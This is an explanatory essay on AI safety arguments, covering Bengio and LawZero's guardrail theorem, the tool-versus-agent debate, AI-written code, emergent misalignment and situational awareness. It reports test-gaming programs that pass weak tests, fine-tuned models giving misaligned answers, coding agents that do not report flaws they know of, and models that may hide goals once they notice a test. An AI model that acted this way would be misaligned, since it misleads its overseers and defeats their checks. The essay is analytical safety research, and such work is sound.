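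This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but it isn't when a paramedic urgently needs to know a dose. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis. The rule also uses the same network to produce an answer and estimate its risk, so a predictor that underestimates harm will let its own harmful answers through. The theorem is about how often training produces a predictor that does this on a large scale.

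### What makes a predictor dangerous

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its entire deployment, guardrail included, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with a deployment that never answers anything. They calculate this increase using the honest posterior *P*ₙ, the probabilities that the prior and the data support, rather than the predictor's own estimates. Suppose H has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the system stays silent, and A_safe is 0.7. A predictor is then dangerous if using it raises that probability above about 2 in 10,000.

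The threshold α applies to each answer separately, while A_safe applies to all answers together, so even a perfect predictor could satisfy α and violate A_safe. With α = 0.05, the guardrail releases an answer that raises the log-odds of H by 0.01. If a thousand such answers add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and the probability of H rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 69 percent.

Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would stay within A_safe. They suggest giving each deployment a total risk budget and subtracting each answer's risk from it, but they leave the details to future work. The assumption also covers the scaffold's rule for choosing between several self-fulfilling forecasts, since a bad rule could make a deployment dangerous even if every probability it used were correct.

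### Deriving the bound

Training heavily favors accurate predictors by design. Testing whether it also favors dangerous ones requires comparing predictors of similar accuracy, so Bengio and colleagues divide predictors into *loss bands* by their score on the training objective. A predictor identical to *P*ₙ scores zero, and the bands are equal intervals above zero.

The bound has two factors:

- **R_shell** describes networks before training. Imagine drawing networks with random settings and keeping those whose loss falls in a particular band. Some fraction of them will be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
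- **C_bad** describes what training does to that fraction. If one in a billion random predictors in a band is dangerous, but one in a million trained predictors in the same band is, training has enriched the band a thousandfold. C_bad is a limit on this enrichment that holds in every band and at every step.

Let *D* be the set of dangerous predictors and *B* a band. Let ν_0 denote probabilities before training and ν_t probabilities after *t* training steps. The proof has three parts.

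1. Split the probability by band. A run can reach a dangerous predictor only in some band, so ν_t(*D*) is the sum, over all bands, of ν_t(*D* | *B*) × ν_t(*B*).
2. Limit each band. By the definitions of the two factors, ν_t(*D* | *B*) ≤ C_bad × ν_0(*D* | *B*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.
3. Add the bands up. The probabilities ν_t(*B*) sum to 1, so

ν_t(*D*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, suppose there are only two bands. Before training, the dangerous fraction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the high-loss band and 10⁻⁹ in the low-loss band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹. Training puts 95 percent of runs in the low-loss band and multiplies the dangerous fraction within each band by at most 1,000. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶, or about 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem's simpler formula, C_bad × R_shell, gives 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶. If C_bad were 10⁹, the formula would give a bound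 of 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Formally, the theorem requires only that some finite C_bad exist. This condition excludes very little, because training can't raise a fraction above 1. In practice, only the sizes of the two factors matter. Bengio and colleagues make much the same point when they call the theorem "algebraic" once limited enrichment is granted.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

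The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio (2025) compared this to the board game Go in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only one move in a hundred is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes about a hundred moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

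The paper's version concerns a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy to begin with. Bengio and colleagues suppose that the chatbot would have to influence each person gradually, and that the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. That makes 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

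0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The paper adds that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however the errors are related.

The comparison with Go is awkward for LawZero's argument, because programs that play Go well are just as rare among random programs, yet training routinely finds them by rewarding winning. Rarity alone therefore doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument also needs the claim that LawZero's training never rewards anything like winning. Moreover, a good Go program's hundred correct moves all come from something general it has learned about the game, so they aren't independent coincidences.

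### One error behind every judgment

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose 1 predictor in 10,000 in some band underestimates any harm that builds up gradually, and this one fault makes all 10,000 of its judgments about the chatbot wrong. The dangerous fraction in that band is then at least 10⁻⁴, and so is R_shell. With a C_bad of 1,000, the bound is at least 10 percent.

Testing judgments one at a time would hardly distinguish this case from the reassuring one. If the other predictors still err independently 1 percent of the time, the overall error rate on any single judgment is 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent. But a predictor that has already misjudged three turns will misjudge a fourth about 99 percent of the time.

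A neural network should be expected to repeat the same errors across many answers, because it answers new questions by reusing what it learned from old ones. LawZero's design depends on this reuse, since it requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. If the predictor is wrong about how people become dependent on a chatbot, it will be wrong in every conversation where that matters.

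An appendix to the paper puts the rarity argument in geometric terms, which also show the effect of shared errors. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question. The loss roughly fixes the arrow's length, and the predictor is dangerous if the arrow points far enough toward the questions that matter for H. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter, and harm requires 2 percent of the total squared error to fall on those 10,000. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, their average share is 1 percent, and by the appendix's formula the probability of reaching 2 percent is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. If the errors instead come in blocks of 10,000 that always rise and fall together, with one block covering the questions that matter, only 100 independent directions remain and the probability is about 16 percent.

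Bengio and colleagues count only *independent* errors when they measure how much coordination a harm needs, and they warn that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions that the objective barely penalizes. They argue that a predictor that consistently misreads danger should end up in a band with higher loss, because its errors would clash with paraphrases, contradictions and related facts elsewhere in the data, and because the objective must give a guaranteed share of its weight to questions about harm.

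Moving dangerous predictors to a high-loss band doesn't reduce R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any band. It does lower the bound in the sharper version of the theorem in the appendix, which weights each band by how often training lands in it. Suppose the dangerous fraction is 10⁻⁴ in one high-loss band that finished runs reach one time in a million, and 10⁻⁹ everywhere else. With an enrichment of 1,000, the simple bound is 10 percent, but the weighted one is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. This is a good answer to the objection if shared errors raise the loss that much, which has to be tested by experiment.

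Uncertainty estimates offer a second defense. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that neural networks will always make mistakes, and proposed that the predictor also estimate its confidence in each answer, so that the system can reject questions on which it is unreliable. This protects against the predictor's poor estimates of gradual harm only if it assigns them low confidence.

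Another simple fault could disable the guardrail, which compares the risk after release with the risk after silence. A predictor that ignored this distinction would give the same number for both, so the difference would be zero and every answer would pass at any positive α. Such a predictor could predict the chemistry perfectly and have no hidden goal, yet the guardrail would still let through the answer about the toxin. Ignoring the distinction might also raise the training loss only slightly, because releasing an answer makes almost no difference to H for most questions. The guaranteed share for harm questions helps here only if release matters in enough of them.

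### Does training favor dangerous predictors?

C_bad would be large if training favored dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. Consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points directly toward dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. Training responds to features such as the size and direction of its adjustments, and some of these might correlate with dangerousness.

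Training tends to find simple networks more easily than complex ones. If judging each conversation by its latest turn is simpler than tracking a person's decline over months, training could favor networks that miss gradual harm, even without any signal about harm. It could also favor deceptive networks if they turn out to be simpler than honest ones. Consequence-invariance doesn't rule out either effect.

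The appendix estimates how bad such accidents could get. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the enrichment to grow at most in proportion to the number of independent errors that the harm requires, rather than to the astronomical number of possible questions. This limit is loose, since a logarithm of 10,000 for 10,000 independent errors would mean an enrichment of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴³. In the chatbot illustration, the result would still be negligible, because 10⁴³⁴³ × 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁵⁷. But an R_shell of 10⁻⁹ would be far too large to offset that enrichment. If all the errors have one source, the estimate allows only a modest enrichment, though dangerous predictors are then far less rare to begin with.

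The paper also has a simpler result that does not rely on the claim about enrichment. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches *P*ₙ, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as that of *P*ₙ. This argument does not need C_bad, but it holds only in the limit, which no real training run reaches. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that people would use in practice.

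### What experiments could show

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, and propose trying to refute claims about them instead. Researchers could train many predictors, group them into narrow bands of loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding several would show that R_shell or C_bad is larger than claimed.

Failing to find a dangerous predictor would prove much less than finding one, just as a run of failed attempts is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. To support a figure of 10⁻⁹ with 95 percent confidence, researchers would have to draw about three billion random predictors from a band and find none dangerous. They would struggle to get that sample, because networks with random settings almost never predict well enough to fall in the low-loss bands. They would also need *P*ₙ to decide whether a predictor is dangerous,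 and since nobody can calculate it, they would have to use a substitute. Bengio and colleagues accept that probes can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it without a supporting argument about the structure of R_shell.

When LawZero announced the result, it described the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and added that the case was not an absolute guarantee. The second description is more accurate, because the paper doesn't estimate either factor for any real network. "Extremely small" is therefore a conjecture about what those estimates would be.

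*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests seven current language models for one of the properties that LawZero wants to train for, consistency among a predictor's probabilities. None of the models was trained by LawZero's method. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with a hidden purpose would have trouble keeping its probabilities consistent, since its objective penalizes conflicts between its answers and its explanations. As an example of consistency, suppose a model is given a news source's track record and assigns a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. If it gives a report a 0.9 probability of being true when the source is careful and 0.5 when the source is careless, its overall probability for the report should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

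The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average inconsistencies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so the check can expose some inaccurate answers even when nobody knows the right one.

The study also has some bearing on shared errors. For most of the models, the persistent inconsistencies varied from question to question rather than leaning in one direction. But on one type of question, about claims with several linked parts described only in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 log-odds below what its other answers implied, or about 8 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Errors can evidently lean the same way within a subject even if they mostly cancel out across subjects.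 None of this measures R_shell or C_bad. The test only compares a model's answers with each other, so a predictor that underrated gradual harm in all its answers could easily pass.

### The posterior as judge

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes a 2025 result by Bengio and others about a guardrail that blocks an action if any theory of the world that still seems plausible gives too high a probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. The critique argues that, for a system with open-ended uses, checking this requirement amounts to checking that the system's picture of the world is good enough, which is the same safety problem the guardrail was meant to solve.

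The 2026 theorem avoids that condition because it measures danger by *P*ₙ rather than by the truth. The difficulty returns when we ask whether people will actually be safe. If the data contain almost no records of slow psychological harm, *P*ₙ may underestimate that harm. A predictor that copies *P*ₙ faithfully then counts as safe even though its users come to harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether *P*ₙ recognizes the relevant hazards.

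A similar complaint about C_bad is partly fair, because anyone who assumes that training doesn't much favor dangerous predictors has already assumed a good part of the conclusion. But the theorem does divide one vague worry into two quantities, so researchers can study how common dangerous predictors are separately from how much training favors them.

### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem, like the rest of LawZero's safety argument, isn't meant to cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built on the predictor. But even an honest mistake makes a predictor dangerous by definition if it raises H far enough. The theorem also excludes inputs designed to fool the predictor and data selected so that *P*ₙ itself steers people toward harm. The bound applies to a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave groups of interacting predictors to future work.

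The theorem also assumes that the system releases only a probability for a stated claim, or no answer, so the guardrail only has to judge what people will do once they know that probability.

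## Program code and plans as outputs

A probability has no effect until someone acts on it. Many people would rather ask an AI for a plan or a program, and once someone runs a program, the computer carries out every step.

A program has the affordances of the machine that runs it. Suppose a clinic asks an oracle for software that reminds patients of appointments. The oracle runs on a sealed computer and can only print text. But the clinic's server holds patient records, sends email and connects to the internet, so the program can do things the oracle can't. For the capability-limited argument, a complete list of the oracle's affordances would have to include those of every machine on which people might run its code.

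The program can also be an agent. A few dozen lines are enough for a loop that reads the state of a computer system, prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Plans can lead to agents too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that if somebody asks a non-agentic system how to cure cancer, the answer could include building an agent to do it. A reader would probably notice that step in a one-page plan, but could easily miss its equivalent in 50,000 lines of code.

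A low-bandwidth oracle couldn't supply the program either, since even 30 lines of code take up roughly 8,000 bits.

### One line between a tool and an agent

Karnofsky once wrote out his idea of a tool as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, and called it the "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky quotes it in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. In simplified form, it looks like this:

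```
1  score = build_score(request)
2  for each plan in possible_plans:
3      outcome = predict(plan, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value > best_value:
6          best_value = value; best_plan = plan
7  report(best_plan)
```

Line 1 turns a request, such as "get me to the airport cheaply", into a rule that gives every outcome a number. Karnofsky assumes the program can interpret requests about as well as a person. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of possible actions. Line 3 predicts what would happen if somebody carried out each action, using a fixed body of data too large for anyone to read. Line 4 scores that outcome, and lines 5 and 6 keep the best action so far. Line 7 displays the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

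If an engineer changes "report" to "execute" on line 7, the program becomes an agent. The search stays the same, so the capability-limited argument for this tool depends on that one word.

The pseudocode also supports Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick its users. Lines 2 to 6 might select a ruthless plan, but line 3 predicts the results of carrying out the plan, not the results of someone reading about it.

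### Plans that the reader cannot check

Yudkowsky replied that the sketch leaves out the hard parts: how the program understands the user's wishes, models the world, finds good plans without trying them all, and explains a plan to a person.

No computer could try every possible plan, and Google Maps doesn't try every route. Yudkowsky suggests that it might use a method like weighted A*, which examines promising routes first and guarantees a result within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.2 and the best route takes 50 minutes, the method may return any route of up to 60 minutes, depending on details of the algorithm. This hardly matters for a drive, but if the plan is for reforming a bank, similar details that nobody chose with banks in mind could determine which of many good-enough plans people see.

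A planner that outperforms people may also need to write programs for its own use. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing software, and a planner would need the same skill to match them.

People may be unable to check an oracle's plan. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. Yudkowsky says that if an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify that the protein will fold as the oracle claims. This example is dated, because laboratories can now check a fold with separate prediction software as well as by making the protein, but neither check shows what the protein will do to a patient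 over ten years.

After several answers they can't verify, users will want the program to prefer plans they can understand. Line 3 must then predict how a reader will react to the report, and line 5 will choose a plan based partly on that prediction, so the program will be optimizing its effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky adapts a commenter's example in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The reply was accurate, and it got rid of the disease at no cost. Other ways of scoring replies lead to other failures. If the program scores how good the result is and ignores accuracy, it may tell a useful lie. If it scores the patient's happiness, it may persuade the patient to take drugs.

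### Can designers keep the report separate from the search?

One reply, from the 2012 forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, is that a tool would normally choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so programmers would have to build in the manipulation on purpose. The pseudocode supports this, because "report" comes after the loop. Another participant objected that a general predictor has plenty of data about its own behavior and could consider that behavior like any other fact, without special programming. Designers would then need something like LawZero's questions about interventions to keep the choice of answer separate from its presentation.

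A second reply is that people can read the justification and reject any cancer cure that kills the patient. Inspection can catch obvious harms, but *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* explains why it gets less reliable as the search gets stronger. Suppose an inspector would approve 1,000 of a million possible plans, and one of those 1,000 is a disaster that looks better than all the others. A search that picks at random among the approved plans will select the disaster one time in a thousand. A thorough enough search for the most attractive plan will always select it, even if no one designed it to deceive the inspector.

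Yudkowsky didn't completely deny that a tool might be safer than an agent. He argued that designing the mathematics for a safe tool isn't much easier than for a safe agent, whatever the system is called. The first reply seems right about the program Karnofsky wrote, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to the program people would ask for next, once they tired of plans they couldn't understand.

### An oracle writes code for a robot

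A LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues raised the problem again for an oracle that selects its answers only for truth. One participant held that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another answered that it depends on how developers create the system, not on what people do with its outputs. Powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs that cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent therefore has to change its output when people change how they will respond. An oracle doesn't, because whether an answer is true doesn't depend on the response. (The participant set self-fulfilling forecasts aside.)

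Engineers could test whether a system is an oracle or an agent by telling it in one run that they will load its code into a warehouse robot, and in another that they will delete the code unread. An oracle should write the same program both times. An agent that wanted the robot to open a certain door would have a reason to include the door-opening code only in the first run, assuming it believed the engineers.

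Another participant agreed that an oracle is probably fine if some random process connects its answers to the world, but said that people use answers in very predictable ways. For example, they ask what code to put into a robot and then install it. The participant asked whether an oracle trained for truth could exert optimization pressure on the world when people use it so directly.

An oracle with no goals of its own could still output a dangerous program if the question contains a goal. Suppose engineers ask which program of at most 1,000 lines would make a robot move the most boxes per hour. The correct answer is a program that is extremely good at moving boxes, and it may make the robot knock down anyone who slows it down. The oracle has only stated a fact about programs, and would have stated it whatever the engineers planned to do. The danger comes from asking for the program that moves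 the most boxes and then loading it onto the robot. The motivation-limited argument can still hold for the oracle, but it doesn't hold for the robot.

A looser question causes a different problem. Many programs would make the robot stack boxes, and some of them would stack the boxes in front of the fire exit. Requiring a true answer doesn't determine which of these programs the system outputs. Another participant made a similar point about the paper's design, noting that several models of the world may fit the data and each may give a consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. Developers who want to use the motivation-limited argument therefore have to explain what determines the choice, which depends on how the system produces its code.

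### Predicting code, searching for it and judging it

A system that *predicts* what a programmer would write fills in the details missing from a request with what programmers usually do. If asked for code that makes a robot stack boxes, it will rarely write code that blocks the fire exit, even if the request doesn't mention the exit. But it also repeats programmers' usual mistakes, and it may sabotage the code if the surrounding text suggests a malicious author.

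A system that *searches* for code that passes a set of tests selects for anything that passes, including programs people wouldn't write. Suppose an honest solution turns up once in a million tries, while a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected results turns up once in 10,000. About 99 percent of the programs that pass will then be fakes. Real tests can be this weak. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reused an existing collection of security tests, and its experts found that a program could pass some of them just by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests to check behavior.

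Search is also the method most similar to how an agent works. If the tests run in a sealed simulation, the search selects code only for its effects inside the simulation. But if the tests measure sales or clicks after real customers use the program, the search selects code for its effects on the world, and the main premise of the motivation-limited argument no longer holds.

The remaining option is to estimate whether code is safe, which suits LawZero's predictor because the output is still a probability. Someone else has to write the code, though, and the estimate can be wrong. If the predictor wrongly clears one dangerous program in a thousand, an attacker who submits 10,000 dangerous variants will get about ten through. The same can happen without an attacker if developers generate thousands of programs and keep whichever gets the best safety estimate.

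### Models copy flaws from the code around them

Evidence that code predictors copy mistakes goes back to Codex, an early OpenAI model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test on 158 short programming problems. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Before each problem, they showed the model three worked examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

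The researchers called this misalignment because Codex could write better code and, they assumed, could learn to tell when users wanted that. They thought confusion from the odd input probably didn't matter much, because the public code the model learned from contains many such bugs.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the effect was far larger. Four models had to finish a function that might already contain a bug. Their success rates were 41 to 55 percent when the beginning was clean, but only 0.5 to 3.1 percent when it was buggy. The task was harder because the models had to work around the bug as well as avoid adding to it.

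Much stronger models still copy flaws from surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real software projects and asked five AI agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure (for example, because it checked that data would fit in the available memory) and one where it wasn't. Insecure surroundings reduced the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91 percent to 42 percent. Warnings about copying bugs and general reminders about security narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

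The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate application alongside existing ones that they did not need to read. In that case, insecure existing applications reduced the share of programs that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the time. Yet three of the five models never mentioned the flaw when they handed in their work, and the best did so in 12 percent of cases. This suggests that it helps to have models review code as well as write it. If 58 programs in 100 have a flaw, and a review catches 70 percent of those with no false alarms, about 17 flawed programs remain alongside 42 sound ones. The flawed share falls from 58 percent to 29 percent, a real improvement that still leaves many flawed programs among those that pass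 review.

None of these results is evidence of a motive. A model that omits a memory check because the neighboring code omits it would do so whether or not anyone could exploit the gap. The results therefore don't undermine the motivation-limited argument, but the flaw can still let an attacker in. Today's agents have had a lot of training besides prediction, so the 2026 results don't show that prediction alone causes the copying.

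### Training on insecure code can change more than the code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o and other models on examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code they didn't ask for, without warning them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and offered dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples are enough to cause it, but it largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course. The effect seems to depend more on what the code implies about its author than on the flaws themselves.

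The same paper reports that the models already contained a pattern of internal activity linked to such behavior. Removing this pattern throughout the extra training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model without the extra training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

Mixing in harmless data can hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard test questions. The rate rose to 25 percent when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code, and with the same instruction it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the data was insecure code. The security-course version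 wasn't entirely safe either, since GPT-4.1 trained on it misbehaved when a question resembled the training prompts.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. A skeptical paper, *Position* (2026), reports that after a model was trained on harmless statements of aesthetic preference, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.0 percent after training on misaligned code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on 13 harmful datasets, nearly all paired with controls that had the same prompts but good answers. The controls caused almost no misalignment, so the bad answers seem to matter. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, and the measured rate depended on the questions, the AI judge and the cutoff for counting an answer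 as misaligned.

These results are a problem for the motivation-limited argument because LawZero's informal rule would have allowed the extra training. That training used a fixed set of examples, and no signal depended on what the code did when run. LawZero relies on contextualization to stop a predictor from adopting an author's character, and the results show why it needs a method like this. They don't show that a model will plant a flaw in order to use it later. The models had also been trained as chatbots first, so a pure predictor might respond differently.

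### Code arrives faster than people can review it

People could inspect all AI-written code before running it, and they would have many flaws to find. Wu and colleagues gave six leading models 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Between 74 and 91 percent of the programs worked, but only 16 to 25 percent both worked and resisted the attack used to test them. These figures don't apply to ordinary code, because every task came from a place where earlier programmers had made a security mistake, and the researchers favored difficult cases.

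Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average test pass rate of 56 percent for more than 100 models, with no improvement over four years. The best recent model passed 68 percent. Veracode sells code-security products, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but academic results are similar. In an early study cited by *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), about 40 percent of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were vulnerable.

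It is less clear that AI writes worse code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that most of these studies have no matching human-written code for comparison. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes one that does. Researchers gave Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. It repeated the vulnerability more often than it wrote the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure, which is evidence against relying on users to check the output.

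Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44. Total changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

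The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 21 percent of changes, down from about 39 percent.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The evidence also comes from only one, unusually enthusiastic company.

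*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell below 30 percent. A capability-limited argument that relies on a person reading every program before it runs would already be false in many of these cases.

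### What a proof about code guarantees

The number of human reviewers doesn't limit formal verification, because software can check a proof however long the program is. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. In the usual notation, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if condition *P* holds when program *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* will hold at the end. Programmers have to prove separately that *C* finishes.

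A proof covers every input that satisfies *P*, while a test covers only one. Suppose a program makes numbers positive by reversing the sign of any negative number. On many computers, whole numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart and the program may return it unchanged. A million random tests would have about a 0.02 percent chance of trying that number. Anyone trying to prove the program correct would get stuck on that number and discover the mistake.

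The proof guarantees only what *Q* requires, and only if the mathematical model of the machine is accurate. A program can satisfy a careless specification perfectly and still do something terrible:

| Specification | A program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Each number in the output is no larger than the next | Returns an empty list instead of sorting the numbers |
| Transfers never create money or make a balance negative | Lets any customer empty another customer's account |
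| The robot's arm never moves faster than 25 centimeters per second | Slowly pushes a worker off a platform |

The instructions in Wu and colleagues' benchmark had a similar gap, and a proof based on them would have let the same security flaws through.

Where the specification leaves a program's behavior open, a predictor without a motive writes what programmers usually write, which is often harmless. A hostile oracle can look through all the programs that satisfy the specification for the one that best serves its own goal. Verification therefore needs a much more complete specification if the developers can't also make the motivation-limited argument.

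Some specifications are easier to get right because they limit what a program can do instead of describing a good result. Engineers can prove that a program opens no network connections and writes to only one file, or have the operating system enforce those limits. This gives them a capability-limited argument for the program, even if they don't trust the oracle that wrote it. The clinic could apply such limits to the code that drafts its reminders, but the code that sends them needs a network connection.

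## Situational awareness

Developers gather much of their evidence for both safety arguments by watching how a system behaves in tests. A system that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently once people rely on it.

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It has three parts:

- knowing that it is a model, and perhaps who made it and how it works
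- knowing whether it is in training, under test or in use
- knowing how people and software use its outputs, for example that a newspaper will print its forecast

A model can have one part of situational awareness without the others. For example, a chatbot whose instructions include its name may still be unable to tell whether a user's emergency is real. "Awareness" here means only that the model has the information, and doesn't imply that it experiences anything.

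The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as situationally aware only if it also acts on what it knows. Treating knowledge and action separately makes the two safety arguments clearer, because a system can know how people will react to an answer without choosing the answer to get that reaction.

### Why predictors learn about themselves

Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor's training data to the view from a camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events lead to web pages, which engineers then collect, filter and split into tokens. A network that predicts this data well has to learn how the camera works. For example, chatbots wrote far more of the web in 2026 than in 2016, so a network predicts better if it can estimate when a page was written and has learned how chatbots write.

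A model could also infer what it is even if that knowledge never improved its predictions. *Taken out of context* (2023) lists possible clues. The training data may include text from other language models and transcripts of researchers testing what such models know about themselves. The data also come from a small, skewed sample of the places and times in which people have used language, as would be expected if someone had collected them to train a language model.

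LawZero's predictor needs the third kind of knowledge in particular, because its guardrail relies on predicting what will happen if the system releases an answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest predictor forecasts the effects of its own outputs, but they say it doesn't choose these forecasts to bring about a preferred outcome.

### Knowledge without a motive

An agent in the textbook sense picks the output *o* that maximizes

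Σ *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*)

where the sum runs over possible futures *w*, *P*(*w* | *o*) is the probability of each future after the output, and *U* measures how much the agent wants it. Situational awareness improves the estimates of *P*. It doesn't supply a *U*. A predictor may know that announcing a 99 percent risk would start a bank run, and use this only to answer a question about what such an announcement would do.

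LawZero makes this separation of understanding from preference its design principle. The logic is sound, but a particular network could still have a *U*. If training has accidentally produced one, situational awareness makes it much more dangerous, because the network can then work out when to hide its *U* and which answers would serve it.

Awareness can also change a predictor's answers even if the predictor has no motive. In the earlier toxin example, the risk of harm is 30 percent if the predictor answers a real user and 1 percent, from unrelated causes, if it stays silent. Suppose the predictor assigns a 95 percent probability to the request being a test, in which case answering adds no risk. The overall risk after answering is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or about 2.5 percent. Answering raises the log-odds of harm by 0.9 instead of 3.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would release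 the answer.

If the request is a test, the guardrail appears less strict than it would be in use. If the predictor has mistaken a real request for a test, the guardrail releases a dangerous answer to a poisoner even though the risk estimate was honest. The scaffold can avoid both problems by asking the predictor to estimate the risk on the assumption that the request is real.

### Models that notice tests

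The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 was an early attempt to measure these abilities. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests question answering and instruction following. But asking a model about its situation prompts it to consider that situation, so a high score doesn't show that it would do so unasked.

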